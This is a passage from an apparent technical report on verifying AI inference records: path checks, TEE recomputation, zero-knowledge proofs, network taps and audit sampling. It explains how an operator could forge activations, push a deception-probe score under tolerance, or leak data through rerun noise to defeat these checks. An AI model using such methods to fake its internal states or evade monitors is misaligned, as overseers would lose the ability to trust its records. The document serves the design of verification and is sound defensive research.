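*DiFR* treats a misconfigured model as legitimate for a given answer if it writes exactly the right tokens. This makes sense for a customer who pays for text. However, a misconfigured model will often write the right tokens when answers are short. If a 4-bit copy of the model matches on 92 per cent of tokens and the mismatches are independent, a ten-token answer will be identical about 43 per cent of the time.

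The difference matters to a verifier who wants internal states. For example, a user might ask whether a company has ever shared customer data and get the answer "No". The operator's machine ran model B, whose internal states gave a deception score of 0.91. Model A would have given the same answer, and the operator also ran A and recorded its score of 0.08. The seeded token check finds the expected word and the rerun gives 0.08, so claims 2 and 3 pass even though claim 4, that the machine ran A, is false.

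Exact reruns don't help here, because if the operator runs A on the declared hardware with the declared batch size, the record will contain all the right rounding errors. With a program like Cankaya's, the operator wouldn't need that hardware.

The operator has to make B write exactly the same words as A, which greatly limits what B can do to users through the text. But a rerun can't distinguish two models that write the same words, however much their internal states differ. As with Belay's toy network, telling them apart requires something that reads the values while the machine is using them, such as a hook inside an attested program.

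## Checking a record without rerunning the whole model

A full rerun requires the weights and a machine big enough to run them, and many verifiers will have neither. They can still test claim 2, that the declared model produces the recorded internal states. A verifier can check a handful of the model's sums, have a small secure machine repeat a few layers, ask the operator for a mathematical proof, or have two servers check each other.

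### A path from the output to the input

Every number inside a neural network follows from the numbers in the layer before it. One unit of the network is a *neuron*, and the number it passes on is its activation. For neuron $j$ this is

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where $G_j$ is the set of neurons that feed neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. A common choice of $\phi$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Anyone who has the activations that feed one neuron, and the weights on those connections, can check this equation without the rest of the network.

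*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* builds a test on this. It assumes that the verifier already holds a correct Merkle root of the weights. With each answer, the operator also sends a Merkle root of all the activations. Then:

1. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one neuron in the output layer.
2. The operator opens that neuron's activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed it, and the weights on those connections.
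3. The verifier checks the openings against the two roots, then checks the equation.
4. The random number selects one of the feeding neurons, and both sides repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, and so on back to the input, which the verifier knows.

Take a network with three layers: two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output. For the inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ it computes

$$h_1 = \phi(2x_1 + x_2) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \phi(3x_1 - x_2) = 1, \qquad y = \phi(h_1 + 2h_2) = 6.$$

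Suppose the operator wants to claim that $y$ is 10. If it changes only $y$, the verifier computes $4 + 2 \cdot 1 = 6$ and rejects the record. So the operator also records $h_2$ as 3, which makes $4 + 2 \cdot 3 = 10$ correct. The verifier then checks either $h_1$ or $h_2$. If it checks $h_2$, it computes $3 \cdot 1 - 2 = 1$, finds 3 in the record and rejects it. If it checks $h_1$, the values match and it accepts the false record.

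A simpler test would check isolated neurons anywhere in the network. The researchers rejected this because the differences between two models mostly appear in the late layers. A random check often lands on an early neuron, where the equation nearly holds even though the final answer is wrong. A path includes one neuron from every layer, so it can't miss the late ones. (If every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, as in the toy network, following a path is the same as picking one random neuron per layer. The benefit then comes from covering all the layers and not from the links between the neurons.)

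The test is fast. On Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.4. The operator has to send about 3.4 megabytes per path, roughly half of it weights. An operator who keeps the model secret might object to sending these, since several thousand paths would contain as much data as the model itself.

### Different models

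The paper proves that the test will detect a substitute model under two conditions. Models with clearly different outputs must also have clearly different activations, and the test must be able to detect that difference from a few samples. The chance of missing the substitute is then at most the sum of the conditions' failure rates. Nobody has proved that real networks meet these conditions, so the researchers ran experiments.

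One experiment compared two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Both models processed 3,522 pictures of dogs, and the experiment followed 50 random paths for each picture. The average difference along a path never fell below 0.070, even though both models had been trained to recognize dogs. Two dog-cat classifiers trained on different dog pictures differed by at least 0.081.

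For language models, the researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which is the same model after further training, a case closer to the subscription example. The weights differed by about 5 per cent. On 25 short texts, the average difference was 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks of layers and 0.267 in the last. Someone who trained B more lightly could expect smaller differences.

The researchers write that the test never missed a model with very different behaviour, but the verifier would check a different quantity from the one they report. They measured differences by passing both models' activations through the declared model's weights and comparing the results. A verifier can't do this without rerunning the declared model to get its true activations. The path test instead compares an activation in the operator's record with the value that the declared weights give from the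 operator's own recorded inputs.

A substitute with different weights will nearly always fail that comparison too if the verifier requires exact equality. In practice the verifier has to allow for numerical noise, and the published differences don't show how far above that noise a substitute's deviation would be.

### Forged activations

An operator could also make up activations that appear to lead to the answer it wants. The researchers conjecture that this is hard and tried several ways of doing it.

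In one attack on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the forger searched for starting values that would lead to a given output. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations always differed from the true ones by at least 0.373. In another attack, the forger swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens, then searched for activations near the start of the network that would produce this altered output. The smallest difference was 0.031.

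This second result is less reassuring than it looks. The forger changes numbers near the start and lets the real model compute everything after them, so the equation holds in all the later layers, however far their values are from the true ones. The only inconsistency is at the point where the forged numbers should follow from the real input. Every path leads back to that point, and checking it there would probably reveal the forgery, because the attack changes many numbers at once. But only that one step of the path can reveal it, and the paper doesn't report how large the mismatch is there.

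A careful forger would change as few numbers as possible. In the limiting case given by the paper, the operator changes one activation in a layer of $N$ neurons and computes the rest honestly, and a random path has only a $1/N$ chance of finding the change. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, a verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of detection. At 3.4 megabytes per path, that is about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model, so sending the verifier the weights would take less data.

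The researchers accept that an operator could adjust a language model's output in ways that checking a random path would very rarely detect, and they leave this problem open. The problem is worse for a verifier who wants internal states, because the operator may need to falsify only one number. In Belay's toy network, replacing the intermediate value 4 with 12 left the final answer unchanged. If the operator records 12 and computes everything after it correctly, only one equation in the network fails.

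A linear probe's score is the same kind of sum as a neuron's, so the verifier could start a path of checks at the score instead of at the model's output. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would immediately expose a score that doesn't follow from the committed activations. An operator who wanted to falsify the score would then have to falsify activations too.

### Choosing which layers to check

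The scheme by Baser and colleagues also opens committed values and recomputes some of them from the declared weights, but it doesn't treat all layers alike. It estimates from the weights which layers affect the output most and checks those more often. Suppose the verifier picks a certain layer with probability $p$, a fraction $\rho$ of the numbers there are wrong by more than the tolerance, and the verifier samples $k$ of them. The chance of detection is then at least

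$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\rho)^k\big).$$

Even if the verifier always picks the right layer, 100 samples will find a single wrong number among 4,096 only about 2.4 per cent of the time.

The scheme does help against cruder tampering. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, it detected 96 per cent of the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, compared with 83 per cent for TOPLOC, the fingerprint of the last layer. It added 99 milliseconds of work for the operator to an inference of about ten seconds, and the verifier's work took 12 milliseconds without a GPU.

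They also tested an operator that knows the verifier's policy and tampers wherever it expects the fewest checks:

| How the verifier picks layers | Undetected attacks that changed the output | All undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| always the most influential layers | 4.0% | 100% |
| half the time the most influential, otherwise at random | 5.4% | 35.1% |
| always at random | 10.6% | 19.8% |

Someone who only cares about answers would choose the top row, where every attack gets past the verifier but few change the output. An auditor of internal states should prefer the bottom row, because a false record harms them even if the answer stays the same.

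### Recomputing a few layers inside a TEE

A path check covers one neuron per layer. AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues, stores internal states at the borders between groups of layers, called blocks. It checks every neuron in one block.

During normal service, the model runs on the operator's ordinary GPUs. Later the client, which already has the hashes of the stored states, picks a block. A TEE on the operator's premises loads that block's weights and the stored states on either side of it, and checks all of them against their hashes. It then recomputes the block from the stored input $x$ and compares its own result $\hat y$ with the stored output $y$. The block passes if

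$$\frac{\lVert \hat y - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. The TEE never needs the whole model at once, so an ordinary server processor can do the work. In Jin and colleagues' tests it had 16 gigabytes of protected memory. The weights stay inside the TEE, and the client learns only the result.

The operator supplies the stored input used to check each block, but that input is also the previous block's output. If it is false, the previous block fails its own check unless its input is false too, and the client can follow this chain back to the text it sent. A false record therefore contains at least one block that fails, unless the errors fit within the tolerance. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which makes eight blocks of four. If only one block is bad, a client who checks one at random has a 1 in 8 chance of finding it.

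| Model and block size | Extra time per inference | Storage | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 layers | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B, 1 layer | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 layers | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |

At these speeds, checking all eight blocks of the smaller model would take roughly 100 seconds. A client can easily spend that long on a record that matters.

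The tolerance is the weak point of a block check. Because each check starts from the operator's own record, the operator can make a small change at every border between blocks and stay within the tolerance each time. A full rerun shows the combined effect of these changes because it starts from the true input.

Jin and colleagues tested this by adding changes at all the borders, just large enough to alter the model's prediction. With two-byte bf16 numbers, the changes were often about as small as the normal differences between machines run honestly, so no threshold could separate the two. With four-byte numbers, the normal differences were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, and the attack was easy to detect. They therefore recommend four-byte numbers as the minimum for checking inference. They note that an operator would have to compute the changes while the user waits, but they don't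 count this as a guarantee.

Four-byte numbers need twice the memory of bf16, and operators chose bf16 to save memory and time. The overheads in the table probably come from bf16 runs, since the paper's experiments use bf16 by default. If so, the overhead of a safe version would be higher than 4 to 15 per cent.

A loose tolerance is especially dangerous for probe scores. Suppose the internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers with a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 100, and the probe's weights have a length of 1. To lower the score from 0.91 to 0.08, the operator can move the state by 0.83 in the direction opposite to the probe's weights. This is less than 1 per cent of the state's length, so a check with a tolerance of 1 per cent would accept the altered state.

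Noise from an honest run rarely points in that direction. If it has no preferred direction, noise of the same size would typically change the probe score by only about 0.01. A verifier should therefore compare the probe scores as well as the states, with a separate and much narrower threshold for the scores. AFTUNE doesn't do this, but a TEE that recomputes the right block could calculate the score at the same time.

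The client also has to trust the TEE, but as with reruns on the operator's premises, only a few machines need seals and inspections.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a probe score, the statement could be that there are weights that match the published commitment, and that a model with these weights, given this text, yields a score of 0.08. The verifier learns the score and nothing about the weights or the other internal states.

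Such a proof covers every step of the computation, and a single false number can't slip through as it does in a path check. The toy network shows why. The verifier picks two random multipliers, say 5 and 7, and works out what $5h_1 + 7h_2$ should be. (The function $\phi$ changes nothing here because both sums are positive.)

$$5(2x_1 + x_2) + 7(3x_1 - x_2) = 31x_1 - 2x_2 = 27.$$

The operator's false record has $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 3$, which gives $20 + 21 = 41$. The two totals would agree only if the multiplier for $h_2$ were zero, which practically never happens if the verifier draws multipliers from a large enough range. The same is true for a layer with 4,096 neurons, because every number contributes to the total. A complete proof system applies such tests to hidden, committed values and has further tests for functions like $\phi$.

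This requires exact arithmetic. Rounding errors in thousands of numbers would keep the totals from matching, and the verifier couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from rounding or from a small falsification. Proof systems therefore calculate with whole numbers, and many first convert the network to whole numbers. For example, they might multiply every weight by 65,536 and round, so that 0.1234567 becomes 8,091.

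The proof then covers this integer version of the model, not the floating-point computation that ran on the GPU. Their internal states are similar but not identical, so a verifier who compares the proven score with the recorded score still needs a tolerance. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the two versions may produce different tokens. An operator could avoid this mismatch by serving the integer version to its customers.

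The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, a proof system for large language models. According to the comparison by Baser and colleagues, it takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights, and about four seconds to check the proof. In 2026 *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured 388 seconds for the same software on Llama-2-7B, using one consumer graphics card. The proof is 183 kilobytes, much smaller than the data for a path check.

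That timing is a recent measurement of older software, and newer systems such as zkGPT, from 2025, may well be faster. Still, Jin and colleagues put the overhead of both zkLLM and zkGPT at thousands of times that of an ordinary run.

No operator will take 803 seconds to prove every reply. In an audit, however, the operator has to prove only the records that the verifier picks, and can do so after the challenge. At 803 seconds each, 100 proofs would keep one GPU busy for about 22 hours. A company that owns thousands of GPUs could spare that GPU time, provided the conversations are short enough. Larger models would take longer.

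A zero-knowledge proof may be worth the extra computation when the parties can't agree on any chip or building to trust, as with the rival states discussed earlier. The verifier has to trust only the mathematics, the proof software and the published commitment to the weights. As future work, *Towards Verifiable AI* suggests proving in zero knowledge only that the equations along a random path hold. This would take less computation and keep the weights secret, but would still miss most single false numbers.

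### Two servers and a referee

If two servers run the same model on the same text and disagree, a third party can use very little computation to find out which is wrong. Cryptographers call this *refereed* computation. At least one server must be honest, but the referee doesn't have to know in advance which one. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, already settle disputes this way.

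An appendix to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a version for neural networks. Both servers list all the activations in an agreed order, with every neuron after the neurons that feed into it. They pair each activation with a hash of all the activations before it. Each server commits to its list, and the referee searches for the first entry where the lists differ.

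In the toy network, the honest server's list is 1, 2, 4, 1, 6 and the dishonest server's is 1, 2, 4, 3, 10. The referee asks both for the middle entry. Both answer 4, and the hashes beside it match, so the lists are identical up to that point. The referee then asks for the fourth entry and gets 1 from the honest server and 3 from the dishonest one. Both have committed to the same inputs for this neuron, so neither can dispute them. The referee computes $3 \cdot 1 - 2 = 1$ and rejects the dishonest server's claim.

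Each question halves the part of the list that is still in doubt. The path-check experiment on Llama-2-7B committed to about 50 million numbers, so 26 questions would be enough to find the first disagreement. The hashes are essential because two computations can differ early and later arrive at the same value, as in Belay's toy network. Without the hashes, the referee would wrongly conclude that everything before that value was the same.

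For the same reason, a verifier who wants to check internal states should start the search whenever the last hashes in the two lists differ, even if the servers give the same answer.

The appendix sketches a proof that the referee always accepts the correct claim if at least one server is honest, but gives no timings. It also assumes that honest servers get exactly the same numbers. On different GPUs they usually won't, so the search would end at a harmless rounding difference in an early layer. To avoid this, the servers would have to reproduce each other's rounding, as in Cankaya's exact reruns, or both run an integer version of the model.

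The harder problem is finding a second server. It needs the weights and the text, and it must be outside the operator's control, since an operator that runs both servers can make both return whatever result it chooses. An auditor with access to the weights could run the second server. This takes as much computation as an ordinary full rerun, but it makes disputes easier to settle. If the operator disputes the auditor's result, a regulator or a court can settle the matter by checking a single neuron, which requires no GPU and very few of the weights.

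### A correct computation that served nobody

| Method | Cost | What the verifier relies on | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path check | 5.8 ms to commit, 12 ms and 3.4 MB per path (7 billion weights) | a correct commitment to the weights, and an operator that can't forge activations well | claim 2, against a clearly different model |
| Block recomputation | 4 to 15% more time per inference, 6 to 27 s per check (8 and 14 billion weights) | the TEE and a narrow tolerance | claim 2, for the blocks it checks |
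| Zero-knowledge proof | 388 s (7 billion weights) or 803 s (13 billion) per forward pass | the cryptography and the proof software | claim 2, for an integer version of the model |
| Two servers | two full runs, and about 26 questions per dispute | one honest server and identical arithmetic | claim 2, for the whole computation |

None of these methods would stop the subscription fraud. A does yield a score of 0.08 on the finished conversation, so the operator could supply a valid zero-knowledge proof of that score.

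A verifier could also demand a proof that A would have produced these words with the user's seed, which would give the same evidence for claim 3 as the seeded token check. But even a perfect proof shows only that a computation is correct, not that the machine used it to answer the user or that the operator's machines ran nothing else.

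## Looking for computation that was never recorded

All the checks so far start from a record, so they can't detect a model B that runs on a separate rack with logging switched off and adds nothing to the archive.

Evidence for claim 5, that no relevant computation is missing, therefore has to come from something the operator can't switch off or fabricate. Unrecorded computation still uses chips and memory, and its results usually have to leave the building to be useful. Researchers have proposed ways to look for each of these traces.

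### Counting chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 GPUs, or 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If verified work accounts for 95 per cent of those hours, the remaining 36,000 equal 50 GPUs running all month. That is far too little to train a leading model from scratch but plenty to serve B to selected customers. Compute accounting is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on very large training runs than to detecting a small service run in secret.

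### Inspecting a sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an earlier paper also concerned with large training runs, proposes that chips keep evidence of the models they have held. At random moments, a chip's built-in control software would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and store a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.

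The verifier would later choose chips at random from a register of owners and inspect them on site or at a neutral location. An inspector would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read out the hashes. For every hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and a *training transcript* (the data, settings and intermediate versions that led to them). A cluster of machines that both sides trust would rerun parts of the transcript.

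This could expose B even if the operator never logged a conversation with it, because the chip would have stored a hash of B's weights. Shavit mentions that the snapshots could cover models in use as well as in training.

The number of inspections depends on how many chips took part. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so a chip that worked on the secret model for a month has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. If a fraction $q$ of the chips took part, the number of inspections needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding one of them is about

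$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - 0.95\,q)}.$$

Shavit calculates that enforcing a limit of about $10^{26}$ operations per training run on an owner of 100,000 chips would take 60 inspections a year. Enforcing a limit about 200 times smaller, the size of Chinchilla's training run, would take 13,300 a year. If B ran on only ten of the 100,000 chips, Shavit's formula gives about 24,000 inspections a month, more than any verifier could carry out.

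Shavit leaves open how to prove that a training transcript is authentic, and notes that many chips already sold lack the security features the proposal needs. The chip maker must sign the control software, so the verifier also has to trust the chip maker.

Later work collects evidence from the cables that connect the chips to the outside world instead of from the chips. A verifier can then monitor existing hardware and check ordinary use as well as training. This approach also doesn't require a complex chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, who wrote the work on exact reruns, considers such a chip close to impossible between rival states.

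### One request through Cankaya's design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft by Cankaya, describes a complete system for two states that distrust each other. The monitored machines form a closed group, perhaps a few hundred GPUs, and can communicate with the outside only over cables fitted with a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic.

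Suppose a user asks a model on these machines which subscription to buy.

1. The question arrives over a tapped link and the answer leaves the same way. The tap receives both as part of a stream that also contains other customers' conversations, file transfers and administrators' commands.
2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets without working out what they contain. Cankaya wants it to consist of fixed circuits, so that there is no software to attack.
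3. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre, and a glass splitter sends the same signal to the operator. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what it contains, called a manifest. One entry might state that certain hashes cover the answer to a certain request.
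5. Later the verifier challenges a random selection of hashes over a one-way link. The operator has to deliver the matching traffic, and the settings for a rerun, to an isolated room in its own building.
6. The room contains at least three separate sets of machines. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, reruns the model and tests the result against the agreed rules.
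7. The machines compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room in a form that both sides settled beforehand, and nothing else does. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and an investigation begins.

The reruns need fast GPUs, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya's solution is to control each GPU with a small, simple device. The device gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer that the operator claims the model gave, so a rigged GPU can't just repeat that answer.

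If the operator serves B from the monitored machines, the tap records a hash of B's answer even if the operator doesn't log the conversation. When the verifier challenges that hash, the operator can't hand over an answer from A because it wouldn't match the hash. If the operator hands over B's answer, rerunning A with the declared settings will produce different words. If the operator hands over nothing, it fails the challenge.

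This is much better than a log that the operator writes itself. But the tap sits at the edge of the monitored group, and the operator may have other servers between the tap and the user. One of those servers could discard A's answer and send B's answer from somewhere else, so a user's saved copy still helps the verifier.

### Getting from text to internal states

The tap in this design copies tokens but not activations. Activations cross the links between GPUs inside the group, but these links carry far more data and are sensitive to delay, so tapping them would be harder and more expensive.

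The verifier therefore gets internal states from the rerun, where the machines in the isolated room can recompute A's activations from the captured text and apply a deception probe to them. These machines can run new programs, so the verifier can use a probe invented after the conversation, and the operator doesn't have to store any activations in the meantime. However, the rerun again shows only what A computes from this text, which is claim 2.

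Cankaya also suggests that the operator could add fingerprints to the manifest, such as a compressed copy of the activations at the last token. The fingerprints would be harder to fake if the verifier supplied random numbers for the compression while the model was running. The operator writes the manifest, so the verifier would also need a hash of it made before the challenge to be sure that nobody added the fingerprints afterward.

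Even then, an operator could run A alongside B and record A's fingerprint. If both models answer "No", the traffic and the rerun will also match. But the operator needs enough memory to hold both models, and a verifier may be able to check for that.

### Timed questions about memory

A *memory challenge* is a timed question about the data a machine holds. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random numbers, which the operator can't compress, and then asks for the numbers at random positions. If the operator has kept B in 5 per cent of the memory, it must have discarded 5 per cent of the random numbers. Each question then has a 1 in 20 chance of being about a missing number, and the probability that at least one of 100 questions is about a missing number is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 per cent.

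The operator could store the missing numbers on another machine and fetch them when asked, so the verifier times the answers. According to hardware figures that Cankaya collected, reading from a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for another server's memory and about 3,000 for a very fast disk. A deadline between 200 and 1,000 nanoseconds would therefore expose an operator who fetched the numbers from either.

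Such a wipe removes everything the operator had stored in the machine's memory. If the verifier also wipes the disks, B's weights can return only over the tapped link, where they leave hashes that the verifier can challenge. The machines are out of service during the wipe, which Cankaya estimates would take tens of minutes for the memory of a whole group of servers and hours for the disks.

Verifiers could also use memory challenges during normal service, asking for random pieces of the data the operator claims to hold. Correct, prompt replies about A's weights would show that A is loaded, but not that A produced any particular output, unless the declared data left no room in memory for B.

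Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps, and they are less mature. Other researchers have demonstrated related methods with a probe close to the memory, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### How much can still get out

Taps at the boundary are meant to stop B's results from leaving unnoticed, though the operator can still run B in secret. For this to work, the verifier has to be able to recompute the outgoing traffic from all the incoming traffic, the declared weights and the settings. Any outgoing traffic the verifier can't recompute could carry a hidden message.

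*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that removes much of this freedom. The gateway overwrites some arbitrary numbers in network packets with random ones, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message. The operator and the verifier generate the random numbers together, so that neither can control them. Each commits to a string of bits before seeing the other's, then both reveal their strings, and the gateway combines them by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. For example, if the operator reveals 1011 and the verifier reveals 0110, the result is 1101.

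The answers can carry more hidden data, because a rerun has to tolerate numerical noise. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance lets the operator hide about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second. A one-terabyte file, the size of a large model, would take under three days. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage. By comparison, an operator that signals by faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

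*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* focuses on measuring this leftover freedom. The better a permitted computation predicts each token of a randomly chosen output, the less capacity that output has to carry the results of undeclared work. The paper offers three ways to do the recomputation confidentially. The operator can run it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can run it inside one the operator controls, or the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

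### Guards, cables and secrets

All of this fails if a cable bypasses the tap. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap's cabling, and everyone who enters and the devices they touch. The operator must not have sole control of the guards and cameras. Inspectors would also periodically examine a random sample of the optical parts. This is feasible because a fibre splitter is just two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

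The operator also has to keep its outgoing traffic explainable, which may be difficult because servers send out temperature readings, precise times and error reports that no rerun can reproduce. Cankaya and colleagues would have the agreed rules limit such data. In the working draft, Cankaya asks readers how feasible it is to explain all outgoing traffic, and what engineering compromises that would require.

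An operator will object to letting an outside verifier's devices read its customers' conversations. In Cankaya's design, only hashes and verdicts leave the building, and confidential data stay inside even in encrypted form. The operator receives a copy of every signal to the verifier and retransmits it with its own equipment, which removes anything hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier's device gets a copy of the retransmitted signal, so the operator can't alter it unnoticed.

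The isolated room is a greater risk to the operator, because the verifier's machines there handle model weights and customer data. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged machine could leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate. The room might need only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a data centre, but every extra room is another place where secrets could leak.

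Information can also leave a building without a data cable, for example through radio waves, sound or the power lines. Cankaya doesn't think anyone can stop this completely and aims to keep it below a few thousand bits a second with enclosures, filters and jamming. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out the one-terabyte file would take about 250 years, but a 300-word answer from B would take about 15 seconds. This defence could stop an operator from smuggling out a model or secretly serving many users, but not from sending out a few short texts.

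A reader commenting on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also objected that exact reruns would force operators to freeze or rebuild their whole software stack, and that serious work would then move to machines outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that running a model is already normally repeatable under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for models in use but not for training. Cankaya had said elsewhere in the comments that it would make sense to start with models in use.

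### What exists and what is only on paper

Nobody has built the whole system. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that explains the idea in simpler terms, passes on Cankaya's request to stress that it is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work. The parts are at very different stages:

| Part | What people have built or tested | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | commercial taps, used for example to monitor stock exchanges | a hashing tap that can withstand attacks by a hostile state |
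| Gateway | a switch by other researchers that cleans traffic at high speed, and a slow software simulation of the new design | hardware that works without a processor both sides trust |
| Exact rerun | repeat runs of several open models under fixed conditions | training, and the full mix of work in a data centre |
| Memory challenge | early wiping experiments, and probes close to the memory | timing over a network |
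| Isolated room | simple devices that tell weapons inspectors only whether an object passed | a version that can rerun a large AI model |

The simulated gateway handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. The switch shows that cleaning traffic at such speeds is possible, but its design assumes everyone trusts the switch.

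The costs are just as uncertain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has tested these targets against a real installation. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a separate research note by Cankaya, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01 per cent to its upfront cost. That estimate excludes the guards and the isolated room, and it assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the expected customer traffic.

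### Machines outside the scheme

A perfect tap on one data centre provides no evidence about another. One commenter on the draft pointed out that a government and its companies could build data centres the verifier doesn't know about, so both sides would need a trustworthy way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this is very important but left it out of the design, calling the solutions more political than technical.

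Shavit's proposal addresses this problem by registering each chip at the factory and recording every later sale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips, so counting new chips seems manageable. Chips sold before the register starts are harder to account for, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate some of them.

A few chips missing from the register would hardly matter for a limit on the largest training runs, which need thousands, but they would matter to a verifier looking for B, which might need only ten. In a country with a million AI chips, a register that was 99.9 per cent complete would still miss a thousand.

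## How many records to check, and what to do about a mismatch

Even if every machine is part of the scheme, a busy service produces far more records than a verifier can check by rerunning the computations, so the verifier has to check a random sample. It should decide beforehand how large the sample must be and what happens when a record fails.

### The chance of finding a false record

Suppose a share $f$ of the records is false. A record picked at random is then true with probability $1-f$, and $n$ random picks are all true with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore

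$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-f)$ checks, which is roughly $3/f$.

| Share of false records | False records in a log of a million | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

*IMMACULATE* points out that the number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the log. A large service can therefore be audited with relatively few checks, but a small share of false records in a large log can still affect many people. If 1,000 records in a million are false, 299 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one.

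The formula allows the verifier to pick the same record twice. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, use the exact version for picking without repeats. For $N$ records, of which $b$ are false, the chance is

$$1-\binom{N-b}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n},$$

where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ records from $N$. With a single false record this is just $n/N$. In a log of a million, 299 checks would find that record 0.03 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance would take 950,000 checks.

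So sampling is likely to catch an operator that cheats repeatedly, for example by running B whenever a customer asks about subscriptions. It is very unlikely to catch an operator that cheats only once, even when the stakes are high, such as by giving a minister a misleading answer just before a negotiation.

All these numbers assume that the operator committed to its records before the verifier drew the sample, that it could neither predict nor influence the draw, and that a check can detect a false record. If the commitment determines the sample, the operator can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the false records. Lim and Yong found that one attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds for the small model GPT-2. They recommend accepting exactly one commitment per request and tying any retry to the original request.

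### Checks that sometimes miss

If a check detects a false record with probability $d$, the chance of finding at least one becomes

$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

With 1 per cent false records and a check that detects half of them, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299. *IMMACULATE* gives an example in which the operator cheats on 10 per cent of requests and a check detects only 1 per cent of the false answers. The verifier then needs about 3,000 checks.

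A very reliable method can still have a low $d$ if it covers only part of each computation. Lim and Yong split a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. Their system always proves the first and last chunks, plus three chosen at random from the other 161, so it finds a single false chunk among those 161 1.9 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of records had one such chunk, the verifier would need about 16,100 proofs. At 1,259 seconds each, they would take one machine about 235 days.

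The value of $d$ depends on the fraud as well as the test. If B answered the user and the operator recorded A's internal states, rerunning A and comparing the states has a $d$ of zero, so checking more records won't help. The seeded token check might detect nearly every long answer from B but few ten-word ones. A verifier should therefore calculate a separate sample size for each fraud it wants to detect.

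### Honest records that fail

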